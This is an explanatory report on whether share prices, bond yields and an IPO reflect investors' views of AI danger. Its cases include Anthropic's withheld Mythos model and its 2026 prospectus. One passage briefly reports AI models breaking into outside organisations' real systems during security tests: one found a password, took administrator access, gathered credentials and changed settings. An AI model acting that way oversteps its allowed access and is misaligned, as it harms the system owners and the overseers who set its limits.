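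An event study starts with how a share usually moves when the whole market moves. Suppose a chipmaker's shares normally rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of a warning and the chipmaker's shares rise 4%, the abnormal return is 2.5%, the amount above the expected 1.5%. Researchers add up abnormal returns over the days around an event and average them across many events or firms, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

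A single warning can give investors several kinds of news. If a developer announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, investors may decide that AI is more capable than they thought, which is good for chipmakers. They may also expect lower sales or new regulation, or start to fear the danger itself. If the first reaction raised a chipmaker's shares by 5% and the others together lowered them by 4%, an event study would measure only the net rise of 1%, not the separate effects.

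Other news around the same time also makes it harder to tell whether a statement moved share prices. The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, and Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time that day. But Nvidia had published a sales forecast far above expectations six days earlier, and US markets were reopening after a weekend when political leaders agreed a deal to avoid a government default. A study of that day alone could wrongly attribute Nvidia's gain to the statement.

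In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Campos-Martins (2024) looked for events that shook the shares of major US AI companies together but not the rest of the economy. These shocks coincided with acquisitions, product launches, new versions of products, and regulation, so the measure combines different kinds of AI news. Volatility also doesn't show whether prices rose or fell, so a shock could mean that investors had become more hopeful or more afraid.

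### From extinction risk to interest rates

Share prices are a particularly poor guide to fear of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that hopes of rapid growth might raise share prices while fear of extinction lowers them. Even the effect of growth is unclear, because growth can raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. They suggest looking instead at real interest rates (rates after inflation), which they expect both rapid growth and a risk of extinction to raise.

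The reasoning starts with someone choosing between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year at a real rate r. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. In the standard version, its value is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption, the amount the person spends on living. The person also discounts next year's enjoyment at a rate ρ, out of impatience, and has a probability e^(−δ) of surviving to enjoy it. At the market's interest rate, spending and lending must be equally attractive:

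1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here E is the average over possible futures, C₀ is consumption now and C₁ is consumption next year. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance σ², the average equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides then gives:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on the real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
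| r | Real yearly rate on a safe loan | |
| ρ | Impatience | Raises it, because impatient people want more in return for waiting |
| δ | Yearly hazard of extinction | Raises it, because savings are useless to people who do not survive |
| g | Average growth of consumption | Raises it, because people who expect to be richer would rather borrow now |
| γ | How fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | Strengthens the effects of growth and of uncertainty |
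| σ² | Variance of growth | Lowers it, because uncertain people save in case things go badly |

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe at more than 10% within a decade. If every investor believed that the chance of extinction over ten years was exactly 10%, spread evenly, the annual risk δ would satisfy e^(−10δ) = 0.9, so δ would be −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05%. Real interest rates would then be about one percentage point higher than if investors thought extinction impossible. A warning that raised everyone's estimate from 10% to 11% would add about another 0.11 points.

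If γ is 2, about half a percentage point of extra yearly growth raises the rate by as much as that 10% chance of extinction. A rise in real rates would therefore suggest that investors expected something dramatic from AI, but it would not show whether they expected it to be good or bad.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument on a forum in January 2023, they concluded from the level of real interest rates that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The markets could also have been wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

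The evidence for the growth term is better than the evidence for the extinction term. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries, and found that real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth. For extinction, they could only review research on mortality and saving. This research is an imperfect substitute, because someone who expects to die young may still save for their children, while extinction would leave no children to save for. People may also keep paying into their pensions whatever they believe about AI.

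Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the growth term, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one exception of this kind. If AI leads to wonderful goods that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar could remain valuable to people who are already rich, and they would have no reason to save less. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in that case.

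### Bond yields around 30 release dates

The most thorough test of how bonds respond to AI news found that yields fell. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it pays off, and it falls when the bond's price rises. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, 16 of them in 2025. The two economists examined ordinary US Treasury bonds and inflation-linked ones, called TIPS, whose yields are close to real interest rates.

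At some maturities, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since outside testers had early access to some of the models, but the early start could also mean that something other than the release caused the fall.

Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, to see how often chance would produce such a fall. Over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the P value was 0.039 after they corrected for testing many bonds. It rose to 0.132 when they doubled the window. Another test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data in time, gave P values of 0.080 for the shorter window and 0.150 for the longer one. This is fairly good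 evidence of a change over six weeks and weak evidence over twelve.

Because some releases impressed people more than others, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, to see whether the expected date of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 release dates and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, with a corrected P value of 0.007 over the shorter window. Dropping any single date made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

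In the formula, a fall in the real rate means lower expected growth, a lower yearly probability of extinction or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty explained very little. Their model also allows for an economy so rich that money no longer matters. This affects bonds the same way extinction does, because nobody needs the repayment in either case. If growth explained the whole change, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, assuming γ is 2. If the two extreme outcomes explained it, their yearly probability fell by 0.098 percentage points. Both figures apply to years more than a decade away.

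The second figure is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the yearly probability would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points. Unless it rose again between releases, investors must have started with a yearly probability of nearly 3%, or about 26% over a decade, and then lowered it each time AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

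They also checked whether a change in the probability of these extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one both worthless. If investors had only come to think extinction less likely, the prices of two such bonds due on the same date should have risen in the same proportion, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. But the ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to run, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly long-term inflation.

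Both versions of Andrews and Farboodi's paper found that yields fell, but their conclusion changed. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No" when it introduced the earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024. By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases moved the prices of assets that have no direct connection with AI. This reasoning does not establish what investors expect AI to do.

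### Objections and other explanations

Yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages may end up poorer, so they buy safe bonds, which pushes yields down.

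A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had used a different model, in which households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives and interest rates are higher well before any breakthrough. Without further evidence, we cannot infer much about investors' beliefs from a change in yields, because two reasonable models by the same economist disagree about which way rates would move.

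Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy households, which save a large share of their income and so increase the demand for bonds. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The second explanation looks weaker, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases. They say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

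The most important objection to these results is that they may depend on which models are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 releases of closed models and 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields, but the difference between open and closed releases was better supported.

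Fear of extinction is one of several possible explanations for this result. Open-weight models are harder to control, so investors who feared them would demand higher rates after each release, as the formula predicts. But open models might also spread the economic gains more widely, or lead companies to borrow money for their own computers, and either could raise rates without any fear. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forward the forecast date of general AI and those that pushed it back, which casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's finding about the 17 dates.

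Andrews and Farboodi responded by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which publish open-weight models. Yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast forward, though the evidence was statistically weaker. They found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around most of the release window. If the release of a new model doesn't visibly move the share price of the main supplier of AI chips, a speech about the dangers of such models would probably need to be very surprising to do so.

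### Newspaper stories and share returns

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used news about AI's dangers instead of releases. The study tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to such news, in which case economists call the risk "priced". Investors should demand this only for risks they cannot avoid by owning many different shares, such as a change in the law that affects thousands of companies, and not for a lawsuit against one company.

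Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Shen then used a program to find 18 topics, each a set of words that tend to appear together, and to estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles for each topic, with an AI model as a second reader, and dropped the four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 discussed a real or possible harm from AI.

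Shen then matched the remaining 14 topics to kinds of risk by comparing their main words with definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven domains. Four domains matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. A topic could count towards several domains. For example, 36% of a topic about politics and regulation counted as misinformation, so an article half about that topic added 0.18 to the day's misinformation score.

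Since investors already know yesterday's news, Shen kept only the part of each day's score that the previous day's score did not predict. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares had responded to these surprises over the past three months, sorted the companies into five groups by the strength of that response, and compared the groups' returns the following month.

Companies in the group most sensitive to misinformation news had returns 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month higher than those in the least sensitive group, or about 6 to 7 points a year, after Shen allowed for other known patterns in returns. In a second test, which considered all four kinds of risk together, only misinformation gave a significant result, and it did so in all 30 versions. The result also held in the years before ChatGPT, so the extinction warnings of 2023 cannot have created it.

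Shen's "misinformation" score came entirely from the topic about politics and regulation, so its name is misleading. Its peaks coincided with events such as the EU AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that such news made the rules for AI clearer. Investors want extra return for owning companies that benefit from clearer rules, because those companies do badly when the rules are uncertain. The most sensitive companies tended to be growing their assets faster, which supports this explanation because fast-growing companies would have more to lose from unclear rules.

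This is plausible, but Shen interpreted the score after seeing the result. News of a new law could also make investors more uncertain, since nobody knows how strictly officials will enforce it. The score was also almost unrelated to changes in a standard index of economic policy uncertainty, though that index covers far more than AI.

The return itself also appears fragile. Before Shen's adjustments, the gap between the two groups was 0.43 points a month and not statistically significant. Shen calculated the adjusted gap in 75 ways, and only ten results were significant at the 0.05 level. In the month after Shen sorted the companies, the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups was only about a twentieth of what it had been. If companies' exposure to this risk nearly disappears within a month, it is less clear why investors would demand compensation for it.

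Shen could not test the effect of fear of losing control of AI. The repository puts that danger in its seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, but none of the 14 topics matched the domain closely enough to receive any weight, so there was no score to test. The collection did contain stories about extinction, including one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", but their vocabulary did not form a separate topic that matched the safety domain.

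A better match might not have helped much, because Shen's method compares companies with one another and works when bad news hurts some more than others. Extinction would destroy a bank as completely as a chipmaker, so investors could fear it greatly without treating the two companies' shares differently. They might still treat the shares differently if they expected fear of extinction to lead to regulation.

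### Two shocks to confidence in AI

Some evidence suggests that investors respond to AI's more ordinary dangers. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied US companies outside the technology sector around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, grouping them by existing ratings of how well they managed environmental, social and governance problems. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had average abnormal returns of −2.9%, compared with about +1% for the best-rated fifth.

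Social ratings, especially those for protecting private data, explained the difference better than environmental or governance ratings. The difference was also larger among companies with more exposure to AI. Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for badly rated companies, but the price of insuring their shares against a crash rose. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had become more worried about rare disasters such as a huge data breach.

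The date is a problem for this study because, on the same day, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled slower increases in interest rates and the S&P 500 rose by about 3%. Ceccarelli and Wang adjusted for how each company's shares usually move with the market, but badly rated companies may have responded differently to news about interest rates. The wider gap among companies exposed to AI is the best evidence that ChatGPT mattered, because there is no obvious reason why a speech about interest rates would have produced it.

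The second event comes closer to a safety warning. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman, and press reports linked the decision to disagreements about safety. The event brought no news of a more capable model. Over three days, the worst-rated companies did about 0.8 percentage points worse than those in the middle, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Ratings again mattered more for companies exposed to AI.

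This suggests that alarm about AI can lower the value of companies that use it. But investors may also have worried that OpenAI would collapse and stop supplying its customers, and Altman was back within five days. The ratings measure how companies look after data, customers and staff, so investors who sold badly rated shares that week were more likely thinking of lawsuits than of human extinction.

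### Warnings and private companies

None of these studies measured the effect of existential, weapons or religious framing. A model release shows what a developer can do, while a warning may contain no new information about the developer's technology. To separate their effects, a researcher could list dated warnings in advance, exclude those that came with a new model or other important news, and measure how the prices of AI shares and long-term inflation-linked bonds changed around the remaining dates. Comparing the changes around warnings about extinction with those around warnings about fraud or bias would then show whether the framing made a difference.

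Finding enough warnings would be difficult. If the part of a chipmaker's daily return that market movements do not explain has a standard deviation of 3%, a researcher would need about 70 separate warnings for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of one percentage point. A single episode, such as the sell-off of February 2026, cannot establish an average effect, however large the episode. Executives also repeat themselves, and a warning that investors have heard many times should not move prices even if the first one did.

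The greatest gap concerns the companies that critics accuse of using fear to raise money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private throughout the period studied. Their investors agreed on valuations in private negotiations, often months apart, and much happened between funding rounds. Google's parent company had a daily share price, but most of its value came from advertising and other businesses. A warning could have made Anthropic's backers willing to pay much more for a stake without visibly moving any share price.

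## How investors responded to warnings in 2026: four cases

At least four times in 2026, investors faced a frightening claim about AI. In February an essay described a scenario in which AI wrecked the economy, and shares in companies it named fell. In April Anthropic withheld a new model from the public on security grounds. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of catastrophe. In October and November Anthropic included its own warning in a prospectus and raised a record sum. The cases show which companies gained or lost value, the order of events and what else investors had just learned. These details are sometimes enough to rule out an explanation for how investors responded.

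### February: an essay about economic collapse

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay of about 7,000 words. It describes a fictional economy two years later in which AI agents have taken over much office work, people who lost their jobs have stopped spending, and prices and incomes are pushing each other lower. Shares in Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and Visa, which all appear in the essay, soon fell, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* reports falls of 4% or more at DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard.

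The essay is about unemployment and lost sales rather than existential risk, but it still helps test the theory that talk of danger advertises AI's power. If that theory is right, money should flow to the companies that make AI. In February, investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, which doesn't show that they moved the money to AI makers. Someone who sells Mastercard shares can hold cash, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange at the time.

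The scenario was also bad for AI developers. In Axios's summary, AI tools quickly become commodities, so customers can switch between them and will not pay much for any of them. A reader who believed the whole scenario might have wanted to sell a stake in an AI developer as well as shares in DoorDash.

IBM's shares fell by 13% in the same week, but Axios attributes that fall to an announcement by Anthropic about legacy code, the old software that many large organisations still run and that IBM earns money from supporting. Investors were reacting to a competitor's product, which could take business from IBM if it was good, whether or not anybody had written a frightening essay. Bloomberg found that a small wealth management company's AI tax tool and a logistics tool from a former karaoke company had each shaken a whole sector in the weeks before, and that some shares moved only because someone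 mentioned the company at an Anthropic event.

These product announcements could also explain the falls that followed the essay, since investors were already nervous about AI replacing existing businesses. "All it takes is somebody to put together a doomsday scenario," Heath Terry, who leads technology research at Citi, told Bloomberg, adding that few investors held strong convictions. If Terry is right, the essay may have set off selling that other news would have caused a week later. President Trump had also announced higher import tariffs that weekend, which gave investors another reason to sell on Monday.

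An event study could compare the abnormal returns of companies the essay named with those of similar companies it did not name. Neither Axios nor Bloomberg made this comparison, and a list of companies whose shares fell omits any named companies whose shares did not.

The best evidence that the essay affected share prices is that shares in a food delivery company, a taxi company and several card companies fell together soon after the companies appeared in it. This is not conclusive, because all of them depend on consumer spending, which tariffs could also reduce.

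The forecast was hardly new. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, had recently predicted that AI could replace most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, according to Bloomberg, which is at least as drastic as Citrini's scenario. But Citrini's essay named companies and described how they would lose money, which gave investors specific shares to sell, unlike a general warning about jobs or extinction. One case cannot establish that specific stories move prices more than general alarm, but it fits what happened in September, when a much more extreme warning described a threat to everyone rather than to particular companies.

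The motives behind the essay are not easy to classify. Alap Shah, who co-wrote it, runs an AI company called Littlebird. He told Bloomberg that the aim was to "galvanize folks a little bit", and also said that software businesses would not erode overnight. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the essay as "science fiction".

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that such a small firm could have so much influence because investors look to independent writers for doubts that bank analysts will not express. He said banks avoid criticising AI companies because they want to handle their share sales. Kedrosky gave no data, but the incentive is real, and it is a reason to be cautious about bank analysts' positive remarks on any company preparing to go public.

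### April: a model too dangerous to release

In early April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make it generally available. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that criminals or hostile states could do great damage with it. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers learned to find them. This warning concerned a near-term danger and was much more specific than a warning of extinction.

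Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, asked why AI developers talk about AI destroying humanity but keep making it, and endorsed an answer by Brian Phillips of *The Ringer*. Phillips wrote that "wildly overwrought claims" had driven the industry from the start, and that calling a product too dangerous to release was "a move the industry has pulled before". The article's title is a joke that a company able to destroy the world could surely do something for a hedge fund.

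The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Amodei and Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time.

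Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the GPT-2 announcement. The timing fits the theory that warnings attract investors, but there is little other evidence for it. OpenAI had also set up a profit-making arm in March, which made a large investment possible, and in April its software had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider as part of the deal, so it had a commercial reason to invest that didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

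GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than its announcement had led many people to expect, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of a similar announcement. But outsiders can more easily check a claim that a model can break into a computer network. A tester can find that out in an afternoon, while the amount of false text that a text generator will spread online depends on how millions of people choose to use it.

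The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks of the announcement. It was the first model to take over the institute's small simulated company network from start to finish. The result showed that Anthropic had not made up the model's hacking ability, but because the network was weakly defended, it did not show that the model could break into a well-protected bank.

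Events between April and October made it harder to believe that AI companies were making up their models' hacking skills. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had got into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. Mills reports that in one incident a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Not all of these incidents involved Mythos Preview, and none is evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction.

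Announcing a real capability can also be good marketing. Holding back a model is a costly signal only if the company could have sold it. According to Mills, Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. A company short of computing power may be unable to serve a large new model to everyone, so it would lose fewer sales by restricting access than it appears to. Restricted access also introduced the model to some of the largest potential customers.

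The most visible market response was a fall in the shares of several cybersecurity companies in late March, after a leak revealed that Mythos existed but before Anthropic announced it. Fear of AI attacks should help security companies if it makes customers buy more protection, so the fall suggests that investors expected models like Mythos to compete with those companies' products or to show how little the products could stop. Axios had noted in February that investors were already treating Anthropic's product releases as a threat to the cybersecurity sector. As with IBM, investors seem to have sold because of what the technology might do to a particular business.

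Anthropic did not choose the date of the leak, so a planned publicity campaign is an unlikely explanation for the price falls. Investors had days to react before the official announcement, so an event study dated to the announcement would miss the earlier movement.

None of this shows whether Anthropic itself gained. It had no daily share price, but it sold stakes in funding rounds before and after the Mythos announcement. In February, investors valued it at $380 billion. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. A critic could say that the company's value more than doubled as it announced a terrifying model.

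The company's sales had grown nearly as fast. Anthropic put its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales multiplied up to a full year, at $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in early April. If investors had gone on paying the same multiple of revenue, the valuation would have risen to:

$380 billion × (30 / 14) ≈ $814 billion

That is most of the $900 billion at which investors valued the company in May, before counting the money they were adding, and it excludes any sales growth after early April. Mythos could account for some of the remaining difference, as evidence of capability or as a frightening story, but so could many other things. A multiple of revenue is also only a rule of thumb, since investors often pay a higher multiple for a faster-growing company. Still, the calculation shows that the increase can be explained without the warning.

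### September: extinction in the week of the resignation

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many observers called the post either a terrible communications mistake or calculated fear marketing, since the company was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

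Anthropic seems unlikely to have planned the episode to impress investors with its power. A company with that aim would hardly choose an employee's resignation, or add that it didn't know how to control what it was building. US law also restricts what a company may say to promote its shares while it is preparing to sell them, so an organised campaign would have been legally risky. The investor David Sacks called for a pause in the share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). The episode could still have helped Anthropic by accident.

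Peck asked several investors what they thought and published their answers two days after the resignation. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that he did not care about the AI apocalypse, and that whether a company might "end civilization" did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were concentrating on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

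Investors who show this kind of indifference may still think the danger is real. A shareholder can protect a portfolio against a bad harvest by owning something that gains value when food prices rise, but no investment gains value from extinction. Peck likewise calls existential risk "hard to hedge".

Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures that would cost money. Malek's example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update in 2024. An investor can estimate the cost of such a failure, compare companies' precautions and sell shares in the careless ones. But Malek also found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds of disaster.

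Peck also reports an argument that danger is good for business, because companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves if models are powerful enough to threaten people. Unlike the theory that danger proves a product's quality, this argument applies even to customers who doubt that AI is much use for ordinary work. They would still have to pay for it, as a shopkeeper pays for a burglar alarm.

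The argument works better for hacking than for extinction. A bank can buy an AI system that looks for weaknesses in its software, but not protection against a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. If Hubinger is right about the state of the science, Anthropic has no such protection to sell. The extra spending might also go to security companies or rival developers. Security companies' shares fell in March, however, so investors seem to have expected a less favourable outcome for them. The argument therefore holds only if customers fear misuse by other people, believe AI is the remedy, and buy it from the company that warned them.

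Singh had a simpler reason to welcome the publicity. Warnings and talk of p(doom) were getting a lot of attention, and "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", Singh said. A roadshow is the series of meetings at which a company presents itself to investors before an initial public offering (IPO). But Anthropic was already getting plenty of attention as one of the most famous companies in the world.

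Other investors thought the warnings could cost them money. Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map" and that some feared the White House might respond by taking a stake in the company. The government had acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, so this was plausible. If a company with 90 shares had to issue ten more to the government for nothing, the existing shareholders would own 90% of the same business, and each of their shares would lose a tenth of its value. An investor who thought a warning had raised the chance of this by five percentage points should pay 0.5% less for the shares. If the government paid a fair price, the existing shareholders would lose some control but no value.

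Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus, so the company seems to have thought the political danger worth mentioning. The backlash explanation matters to investors because alarm about AI could lead a government to act. Investors may then lose money even if the warning is false and nobody sells shares out of fear of AI.

Peck concludes that the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish" for AI companies, at least in the short term, but the interviews can't establish that. Four financial professionals gave their opinions, with one reporting that investors disagreed, and none described buying or selling because of the warning. Kedrosky's complaint about banks applies less to Sarma and Singh, who worked for research organisations and not for banks competing to run the share sale. But analysts may not know why their clients invest, and the clients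 may not know either.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the Sunday before the resignation that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, and said he favoured slowing down. On the Wednesday after the resignation, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board and warned that without better methods "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Any change in the value of AI companies that week would have been a response to all these statements and to any news about sales.

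Researchers could examine at least one kind of price, Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Mowshowitz notes that traders were betting on this value before the company went public, and that it fell by about 4% on news of third-quarter revenue. A similar estimate for 8 and 9 September would be better evidence than interviews, provided that enough people were trading. Revenue growth of 45% in three months disappointed traders enough to move the price, so a warning that mattered to them should have moved it too.

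### October and November: a warning in the prospectus

Investors knew about Anthropic's warning well before they could buy its shares. In August, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company's finance chief was already meeting potential investors and that the prospectus would describe public hostility to AI as a "key risk factor". By 29 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the planned document's most alarming phrase. Anthropic published the full document on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

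In the main passage, which DMNews prints in full, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" unless people develop, deploy and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic adds that this applies "particularly if such systems were misused, replicated, weaponized", or left to operate with great autonomy.

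Anthropic accurately states that people have raised concerns, but does not give its own estimate of the danger. Mowshowitz objects to the passive voice for this reason. DMNews fairly points out in the company's defence that the sentence describes what might happen if safeguards fail, and does not predict that Anthropic's models will end humanity. Amodei was much blunter when he publicly gave his own p(doom).

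Elsewhere Anthropic described financial risks that could worry even a reader who did not believe AI would cause extinction. It warned that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Ortutay. It also wrote that a catastrophe might be more than any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, Nolan reports.

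### What the law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If a registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that readers needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue the company and often its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). The company can be liable even if nobody meant to deceive. US law protects many forecasts by established public companies from such lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

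Lawyers therefore have good reason to include a risk when in doubt. An extra paragraph costs almost nothing, but a company that omits a risk could lose billions if the harm occurs and shareholders show that the company knew of the danger. Anthropic could not have claimed to be unaware of the concern about extinction, because its chief executive and several of its researchers had spoken about it publicly.

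The State of AI argues that this makes the prospectus a different kind of warning. It says that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence and use it to stand out from competitors, whereas managers are legally liable for what they tell prospective investors in a prospectus. That is partly right, because the company would find it hard to deny the danger after describing it to shareholders. But the law punishes false statements and omissions far more than excessive caution, so the passage is weak evidence of how large Anthropic thinks the danger is.

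The length of the list isn't very informative either, because long lists have become normal for new and complicated businesses with cautious lawyers. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus. But the second-longest list in the same comparison of technology companies, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known for warning about existential risk.

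The law did not dictate the exact wording of the risk factors or the rest of the document. Anthropic's founders wrote of AI in a letter to shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". No rule required the letter in that form, so it is better evidence than the risk factors of how Anthropic wanted to present itself. In it, the founders present the danger as a reason to want a careful company in the lead, which appeals to investors only if they also think that a careful company can win. Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's "main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

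### Strong demand

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). It sold 980 million shares for about $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The underwriters then used their option to buy 147 million more, which according to Anthropic brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

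DMNews put in its headline that investors had bought the shares "anyway", which implies that they did so despite the warning. Someone who thinks of danger as a selling point would say that they did so because of it. The amount raised cannot settle the matter. The table shows three invented cases, each with a different effect on the price that investors would pay:

| Effect of the warning | Price without it | Price with it |
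|---|---|---|
| It put investors off | $90 | $83 |
| It made no difference | $83 | $83 |
| It attracted investors | $75 | $83 |

Market observers can see only the last column, which is the same in every case. To fill in the middle column, a researcher would need to compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had published no warning, but the law would not have allowed that company to sell its shares. The closest substitute would be a survey experiment that showed professional investors two versions of the same prospectus, one with the warning and one without it.

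There were other reasons for the demand. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and Compton linked the price to strong demand for Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code. Investors had few other ways to bet on frontier AI, and Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) described the shares as a widely used proxy for the sector. Private buyers that were also suppliers had a further reason to invest, since Anthropic spends heavily on chips and computing.

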